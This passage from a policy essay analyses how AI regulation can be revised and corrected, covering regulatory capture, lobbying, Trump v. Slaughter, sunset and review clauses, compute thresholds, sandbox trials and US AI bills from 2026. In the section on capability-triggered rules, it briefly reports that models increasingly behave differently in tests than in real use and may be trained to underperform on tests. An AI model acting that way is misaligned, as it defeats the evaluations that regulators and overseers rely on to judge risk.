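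The study can't show how often these methods work. Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy had already been captured. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to agree on what would count as capture. None of the countries they discussed was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the interviewees had no reviews to observe.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, took a more alarmed view. They listed 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's final negotiations over the AI Act. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation. Selecting articles this way is reasonable for testing a list of methods, but journalists write about conflict and influence, so the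 count doesn't show how common capture is or how often it changes a rule.

Official consultations look somewhat better. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests for information from US agencies. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. It found little evidence that companies capture agencies through public comments alone by flooding them with technical material.

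An agency may give more weight to a company's comment that cites no sources than to a professor's comment with a long list of references. Tran and colleagues discuss earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Analysing comments also misses any influence from private meetings.

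Companies have meanwhile increased their political spending. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It chose Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as an early target.

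The industry isn't united, however. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A divided industry makes simple capture less likely, since each side can tell legislators what the other leaves out. It may also let the companies with more money at the time of a review decide the result.

### Trump v. Slaughter

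Congress long tried to protect some regulators from political pressure by giving them fixed terms and letting the president fire them only for misconduct or neglect. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse either of misconduct.

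Slaughter sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Six justices held that the limit on firing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed it. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. On this view, voters then know whom to blame when the government uses its power badly.

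The decision directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of commissions have similar protections, which now look legally weak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of the Fed's distinct history. An AI commission would have no comparable history, so Congress probably couldn't give it the same independence.

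The ruling doesn't repeal any rule, and new commissioners still have to follow the usual procedure for undoing one. Presidents gained control of most commissions before the ruling too, but more slowly. In January 2025 the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned within weeks, as is customary, so Trump needed only one more confirmed Republican for a majority. The power to fire the other two Democrats may have sped up a formal repeal by no more than a few months.

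The president's power to fire commissioners matters more for decisions that can be changed without formal repeal. Dickinson writes that rulemaking has become so slow and risky that agencies often use guidance documents and informal enforcement instead. A president who can fire every commissioner can change these much faster than formal rules, or have the commission stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. He can do this at any point in his term, so a company with access to the White House doesn't have to wait for an election or a scheduled review.

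The same power could help remove a bad rule. If an AI commission came to serve the largest developers, a new president could replace its members at once instead of waiting for their terms to end. Justice Sotomayor argued in her dissent that accountability to the president is only one value, and that fixed terms give an agency stability and time to develop expertise. She added that presidents could already influence the FTC through the budget and their choice of chair. The case was about the Constitution, so the ruling leaves open whether presidents or protected commissioners are better at telling good rules from bad ones.

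Congress still has some ways to divide control. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, but that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work. An independent body that studied AI rules and reported to Congress might therefore be lawful, although it couldn't enforce anything. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring more than a simple majority of commissioners for any action. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote requirement would stop either party from repealing a rule alone, but also from adopting one. The ruling doesn't affect state regulators, because it concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution.

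### What repeal counts can't settle

You can't tell from the termination rate alone whether reviewers are correcting mistakes. Suppose 60% of the rules that come up for review are good, and reviewers terminate one in five, the rate that Common Cause found for state agencies. They could reach that 20% by terminating half of the bad rules and none of the good ones, or a third of the good rules and none of the bad ones. In the worked example, the same rule would be worth 36 with the first set of reviewers and 4 with the second, compared with 20 if it were entrenched.

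In these cases, whether revision corrected mistakes seems to have depended on who did the reviewing. The biologists who revised the recombinant DNA guidelines could draw on relevant experiments and years of experience, and most of the restrictions they removed seem to have been unnecessary. The most reliable finding about executive orders is that presidents revoke those of predecessors they disagree with. If the new president is no more likely to be right than the old one, this amounts to the random review in the worked example. State sunset reviews probably fall between the two. Licensing boards with organised members are likely to survive them whether or not they deserve to.

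There is too little evidence to estimate how well revision corrects mistakes in AI laws. Legislators changed the EU, Colorado and New York laws before the affected duties applied to anyone, so they may have corrected drafting errors, but they couldn't have learned from the laws' results. No one has measured how much the recent campaign spending changes the outcome of a review, either.

Researchers could partly measure whether revision corrects mistakes by comparing how often Texas legislators abolished agencies that the sunset commission's staff wanted to keep with how often they abolished those the staff wanted to abolish. The staff's judgment doesn't prove that an agency is good or bad, but they publish it before the lobbying over the legislature's final vote.

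## How to write AI rules that can be corrected

The people who draft a law can decide what happens if nobody acts, how soon someone must review it, and which parts can change without a new vote, but they can't choose who will be in office when it needs revising. Each drafting device corrects one kind of mistake fairly well, but most make another kind more likely.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause, or expiry date, helps end laws that would otherwise last only because nobody is paying attention, since nobody has to care enough to start a repeal. But a useful law can also expire if a deadlocked legislature fails to renew it.

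Drafters can reduce this danger by choosing what happens when a law expires. The law could fall back to a weaker version, so that a six-monthly audit becomes yearly until the legislature decides. It could also continue unless someone objects, as the European Commission's power to amend parts of the EU AI Act does. That power lasts five years from August 2024 and then continues automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, where member governments vote, objects.

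An expiry date can also apply to a permission instead of a rule. In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed requiring AI companies to hold a public charter, with reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. Deadlock usually leaves things as they are, but under this proposal a company would presumably lose its right to operate if Congress did nothing, which is harsh if the company has done nothing wrong.

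A rule can also end when a specified event occurs, instead of on a set date. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. An event makes more sense than a date when nobody can say how long the work will take. But it gives anyone who wants the pause to last a reason to block the agency, and setting up an agency doesn't show that it can do its job well.

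### Mandatory reviews

A review clause requires someone to examine a law but leaves it in force, so deadlock can't end the law by accident. Such a clause suits details that go out of date. The usual failure is that the reviewers find a fault and nobody fixes it.

Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses once a year, and to evaluate supervision and governance by August 2028 and every four years after that. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) compares eight EU digital laws, including this one, against 14 criteria for how well they could adapt. Six of the eight contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that turn a mandatory review into an optional one, and in all eight only the Commission can start a revision. Schrepel concludes that the EU has built ways to detect problems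 with its laws but not ways to respond automatically.

He is right that the Commission has wide discretion, but he slightly understates its duty to propose amendments. He reads Article 112(10) as "may" propose, while the actual wording is "shall, if necessary". The practical difference is small because the Commission decides what is necessary.

Schrepel also writes that Article 7 lets the Commission add high-risk uses to the Act's list but not remove them. This is a mistake, because Article 7(3) does allow removals. The two directions have different conditions:

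- To add a use, the Commission must find that it falls within an area already on the list, such as employment or law enforcement, and that it is at least as risky as the uses already there.
- To remove one, the Commission must find that it no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that the removal wouldn't lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

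A moderate-risk use may therefore have to stay on the list even if it isn't risky enough to be added now. Parliament or the Council can block an addition or a removal. Adding a whole new area requires an amending law. The 2026 delay of the high-risk duties, the largest revision of the Act so far, was also made by an amending law and not through these powers.

Drafters can make a review harder to ignore by requiring the regulator to publish its decision. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July on the largest AI developers, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. At least once every two years, this official would have to decide whether to raise the thresholds for which companies the law covers, and publish the decision and the reasons. The official could still leave the thresholds unchanged, but critics would have published reasons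 to challenge. Schrepel would go further and let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups start a review when some metric passes a set level. That would make it harder for one office to ignore a problem, though companies could presumably learn to use the same procedure.

### Rules triggered by a measured ability

Reviews on fixed dates can easily come too early or too late when nobody can predict how fast a technology will develop. A conditional rule corrects for this by taking effect, or becoming stricter, when a test or an event shows that it is needed. For example, a law could require extra security only for models that give real help with a biological weapon in a government test. Companies would then pay for the extra security only if a model had this ability, and the legislature wouldn't have to pass anything new if the ability arrived early.

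The weak point of an automatic rule is the test that triggers it. Suppose that five in every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 100 models, it will flag four dangerous ones and nine or ten harmless ones, so about 70% of its alarms will be false, and it will miss one dangerous model. Automatically banning a flagged model would usually be a mistake, but automatically requiring more tests might be well worth the cost.

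Developers who know about a test may also train their models to do badly on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly behave differently in tests than in real use. The results can be hard to interpret even when everyone is honest, as Anthropic found with its own policy. And legislators still have to guess which abilities will matter.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a serious incident or a big change to a model. The developer's independent assessor would have to report within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

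The bill's strongest power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", would last the shortest time. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and that the Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. These limits would protect a company from an order that officials issued in a panic and then forgot about. But if the evidence is hard to get, officials might be unable to prove the danger a second time and have to let a dangerous model back into use.

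### Fixed numbers and definitions left to an agency

Most laws on advanced AI use a numerical threshold to separate the most powerful models from the rest. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A state agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but the dollar threshold was set in the statute and would have risen only with inflation.

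That number would soon have become outdated, because the cost of training a model with a given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months (plausible range: five to 14). At the eight-month rate, an ability that costs $100 million to reach today will cost $12.5 million in two years and about $1.6 million in four, even if chips get no cheaper. The law would still cover the newest models, but it would miss cheaper models with the same abilities as those that had first worried legislators.

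DeepSeek provided an early example in December 2024, three months after the veto. It put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, which did about as well as leading American models on many tests, at roughly $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A fixed threshold can also cover too much. If spending $100 million on training became ordinary, a law written for a few giants would apply to dozens of companies, some with harmless products.

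Legislators had a reason to fix the number anyway. An early version of SB 1047 also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That test would have kept up with cheaper training, but critics pointed out that it would eventually cover small models too. The later version used the dollar figure instead, so a start-up or a university laboratory could know years ahead that the law wouldn't apply to it, without worrying that a new agency would lower the threshold. This probably made the bill easier to pass, but Newsom complained in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

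If a legislature leaves the definition to an agency, the agency can correct the number without a new vote, but companies lose the certainty of a fixed number and lobbyists can target the agency as well as the legislature. In the United States, the statute also has to give the agency this power explicitly, because since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

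One compromise is California's SB 53, under which the state's Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update the law's definitions, and the legislature decides. Another is the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change that threshold or designate a model below it, and the developer of a model above it can argue for an exception. An outdated threshold therefore does less damage, because it mainly determines who has to make the first argument.

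The FRONTIER Act is less balanced because it would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which would usually be a reason to lower the computation threshold because they make smaller models more capable. Congress would need to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

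The bill is more flexible about how to judge a developer's safety measures. It sets one standard, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and licenses private organisations to work out how to assess this. Two supporters, the advocacy group Fathom and King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praise the bill for keeping detailed testing methods out of the statute. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, which is a sensible way to keep the methods current.

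But each developer would hire its own assessor, so assessors might compete by being lenient, as critics say credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill would also remove one of the usual penalties for careless work by protecting assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

### Trial before release

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage scheme in which the regulator makes its final decision after seeing evidence. The regulator first either permits an AI system's release or requires the developer to test it on a limited number of users (often called a sandbox). It then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system more widely or must withdraw it.

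Economists would more often recommend a tax equal to the harm the system does to others, since a company that has to pay for harm will try not to cause it. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that such a tax fails when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and the regulator can't observe how optimistic each one is.

For example, suppose a system is worth 8 to its developer and society expects it to do 10 of harm, so society would be better off without it. The developer expects only 4 of harm, so it expects to pay a tax of 4 and releases the system. The regulator could correct for this optimism by charging two and a half times the harm. But a second developer, with a system worth 12 and a realistic harm estimate of 10, would then expect to pay 25 and would withhold a worthwhile product. The regulator would need a different tax for each developer's beliefs. If it decides on release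 directly, it needs only its own estimate of the harm.

A tax based on the regulator's estimate of harm, rather than actual harm, has a related problem. The optimistic developer expects test results to reassure the regulator and so lower the tax.

In the model, a larger trial is more likely to reveal the risk, but with diminishing returns. If μ is the number of users in the trial and κ is the number that would guarantee an answer, the chance of learning something is

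(μ/κ)^α

where α is less than 1. Suppose κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5. A trial with 100 users has a 10% chance of giving an answer, one with 400 has a 20% chance, and one with 2,500 has a 50% chance. The expected harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, so the trial with 100 people runs 1% of the harm of a 10,000-person release for a tenth of the chance of an answer. Even a successful trial leaves some uncertainty.

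Guerreiro and colleagues show that their scheme gives the best result for society in this model, even though the regulator never learns what developers believe. Finance already has something similar in sandboxes, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced in 2015 and more than 50 regulators have since adopted. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's voluntary decision to restrict the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026.

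The scheme corrects two mistakes, the release of a harmful system and the ban of a harmless one, but only under certain conditions:

- **The developer must be able to withdraw the system.** If it has published the weights, the second stage comes too late.
- **The harm must show up in a small group.** A trial with 400 volunteers may reveal that a chatbot gives bad medical advice. It is unlikely to show what happens to elections or jobs when 100 million people use the chatbot, or what a terrorist would do with it.
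- **The regulator's estimate must be reasonable.** In the model, the regulator shares society's beliefs. A regulator that was much too fearful would keep useful systems off the market, and the scheme has no way to correct this.

The model also leaves out the fixed cost of running a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues note that if trials were expensive, some systems would be neither tested nor released. The model ends after the second decision, whereas developers keep changing their systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limits handle these changes better because the regulator decides again in each period.

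### The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that combined several of these devices. Under the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a licensed private auditor would check every six months whether they were following it. Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In exchange, states could not regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

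According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the audits and the preemption would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* gives an expiry date only for the preemption. The difference determines who would have to win a new vote.

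| What expires after three years | What happens if Congress does nothing | Who needs a new vote |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and preemption | Audits end, and states can regulate development again | Supporters of audits and supporters of preemption |
| Preemption only | Audits continue, and states can regulate development again | Supporters of preemption |
| Audits only | Audits end, and states still can't regulate development | Supporters of audits |
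| Neither | Both continue | Anyone who wants a change |

If both expire, neither side can just wait for the deadline, because companies would face state laws again and safety advocates would lose the federal audits. Both would have a reason to negotiate, so this is a better design for a safety rule than an expiry date on the audits alone. But each side could also refuse to renew what the other wanted, and if the talks failed, the country would be roughly back where it started.

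Companies would get three years without new state rules on development, and safety advocates would get audits without giving up the states' powers for good. Some legislators might vote for a temporary bargain that they would reject if it were permanent.

Congress would also learn something, though perhaps not much. Three years allows at most six rounds of audits, and only four if it takes a year to license the auditors. No state could try a different approach to development during that time, so Congress would have nothing to compare the federal rules with. State laws that the Act had overridden could probably take effect again afterwards, but legislatures might need another year or two to write the bills they had put off.

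The draft quickly drew criticism. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, called any attempt to restrict states on worker safety unacceptable. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would stop states from dealing with new harms while the technology was moving fast. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a House Democratic commission also rejected the draft. The laws it would have overridden included a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

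Another worry was that the preemption would reach further than intended. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A company could argue, for example, that a state rule on how hospitals use AI actually regulated how developers build it. Even if the company lost, the case might take up much of the three years.

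The draft never became law. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan took the FRONTIER Act from the draft and introduced it as a separate bill in July. The new bill's preemption is narrower and covers only new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists no expiry date for either the preemption or the audits, so the bill belongs in the last row of the table.

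Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that would let state laws survive if they were more protective than the federal one, but by 29 November she hadn't published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. Obernolte hoped to get the summer's legislation through the House before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

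### Review intervals and the pace of AI

At a panel in December 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator whose AI bill the White House had opposed, criticised a three-year limit on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as Keith reported. The pace of recent progress supports him.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase, and grow from one day's work to about two years' work. METR estimated a slower rate for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling about every seven months.

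| Interval | Example | Increase if doubling takes 4 months | Increase if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Audits in the June draft | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | EU review of high-risk uses | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | Review of thresholds in the FRONTIER Act | 64 times | 11 times |
| 3 years | Expiry in the June draft | 512 times | 35 times |
| 4 years | EU review of governance | 4,096 times | 116 times |

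These projections assume a trend that may not hold, and the later rows are especially doubtful. METR doesn't consider its current tasks reliable for measuring anything longer than 16 hours, so it might not be able to confirm nine doublings even if they happened. Longer tasks also don't translate directly into more danger. Even on the slower trend, though, a model at the end of a three-year law would be very different from the models lawmakers had seen when they wrote it.

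Revising a threshold also takes time after the review. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold couldn't take effect until 180 days after publication. If a threshold becomes outdated halfway between reviews held every two years, the next review is a year away, and the change takes about six more months to apply. That is about 18 months, or four and a half doublings at the faster rate, not counting the time needed to write the regulation.

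More frequent reviews would help some parts of a law but not others. A duty to report a serious incident within 15 days is about equally useful whether a model works for a day or a year, so Congress could leave it unchanged for a long time. But a list of the abilities that auditors must test for could be out of date within months. It makes sense to give these parts different review dates, and to allow an earlier review after an unexpected test result or incident.

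### Rules that are easier to change in one direction

Some rules are easier to tighten than to loosen. The EU's list of high-risk uses is a mild example, because removing a moderately risky use can be harder for the Commission than never listing it. Trahan's revised outline would similarly let states adopt stricter rules than the federal government, but not weaker ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Under Secretary could only loosen the thresholds.

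The threat of a very large harm can justify adopting a rule on fairly weak evidence, but it doesn't by itself justify making the rule easier to tighten than to loosen. Suppose a rule prevents a loss of 100 if the danger is real and wastes 10 if it isn't. The rule is worth having when the chance of danger is above about 9%, so a regulator should adopt it on fairly weak evidence. But if new evidence lowers the chance to 5%, the regulator should drop the rule, because the same threshold applies to both decisions.

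One good reason to make a rule easier to tighten than to loosen, or the reverse, is that mistakes in one direction last longer. Nobody can recall published weights, but a regulator that wrongly refuses permission can change its mind. Rules on publishing weights should therefore be quick to tighten and slow to loosen. A licensing rule for small medical AI companies may be the opposite. If the rule is too strict, some companies will close and their engineers will leave, and they won't all return when the regulator relaxes it. Such a rule should be easy to loosen, as long as the harm from a bad product is limited and the company can recall it.

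The other good reason is that the people who revise the rule are likely to lean one way. If companies will have most of the influence by then, as Coffee expected after a financial crisis, making the rule harder to loosen will offset some of that influence. But officials can also be too cautious, since the victims of a delay get less attention. A short expiry date, like the 90 days for emergency orders, is better for powers that officials would be reluctant to give up.

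Letting an agency change a rule in only one direction is seldom the best way to guard against the riskier change, because mistakes in the other direction are left to the legislature, which may take years to fix them. Requiring stronger evidence or a longer notice period for the riskier change gives much of the same protection and still lets the agency correct either kind of mistake. For instance, the FRONTIER Act could let the Under Secretary lower a threshold after a published finding and a year's notice.

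Letting states be stricter but not weaker has the same limitation, and courts would often have to decide which law is stricter. For example, a state might require incident reports sooner than the federal law does, within 24 hours, but from only half as many companies. The arrangement works well when the federal law is light, because states can add what Congress left out. But if the federal law is too strict, no state can loosen it, and the whole country has to wait for Congress to correct it.
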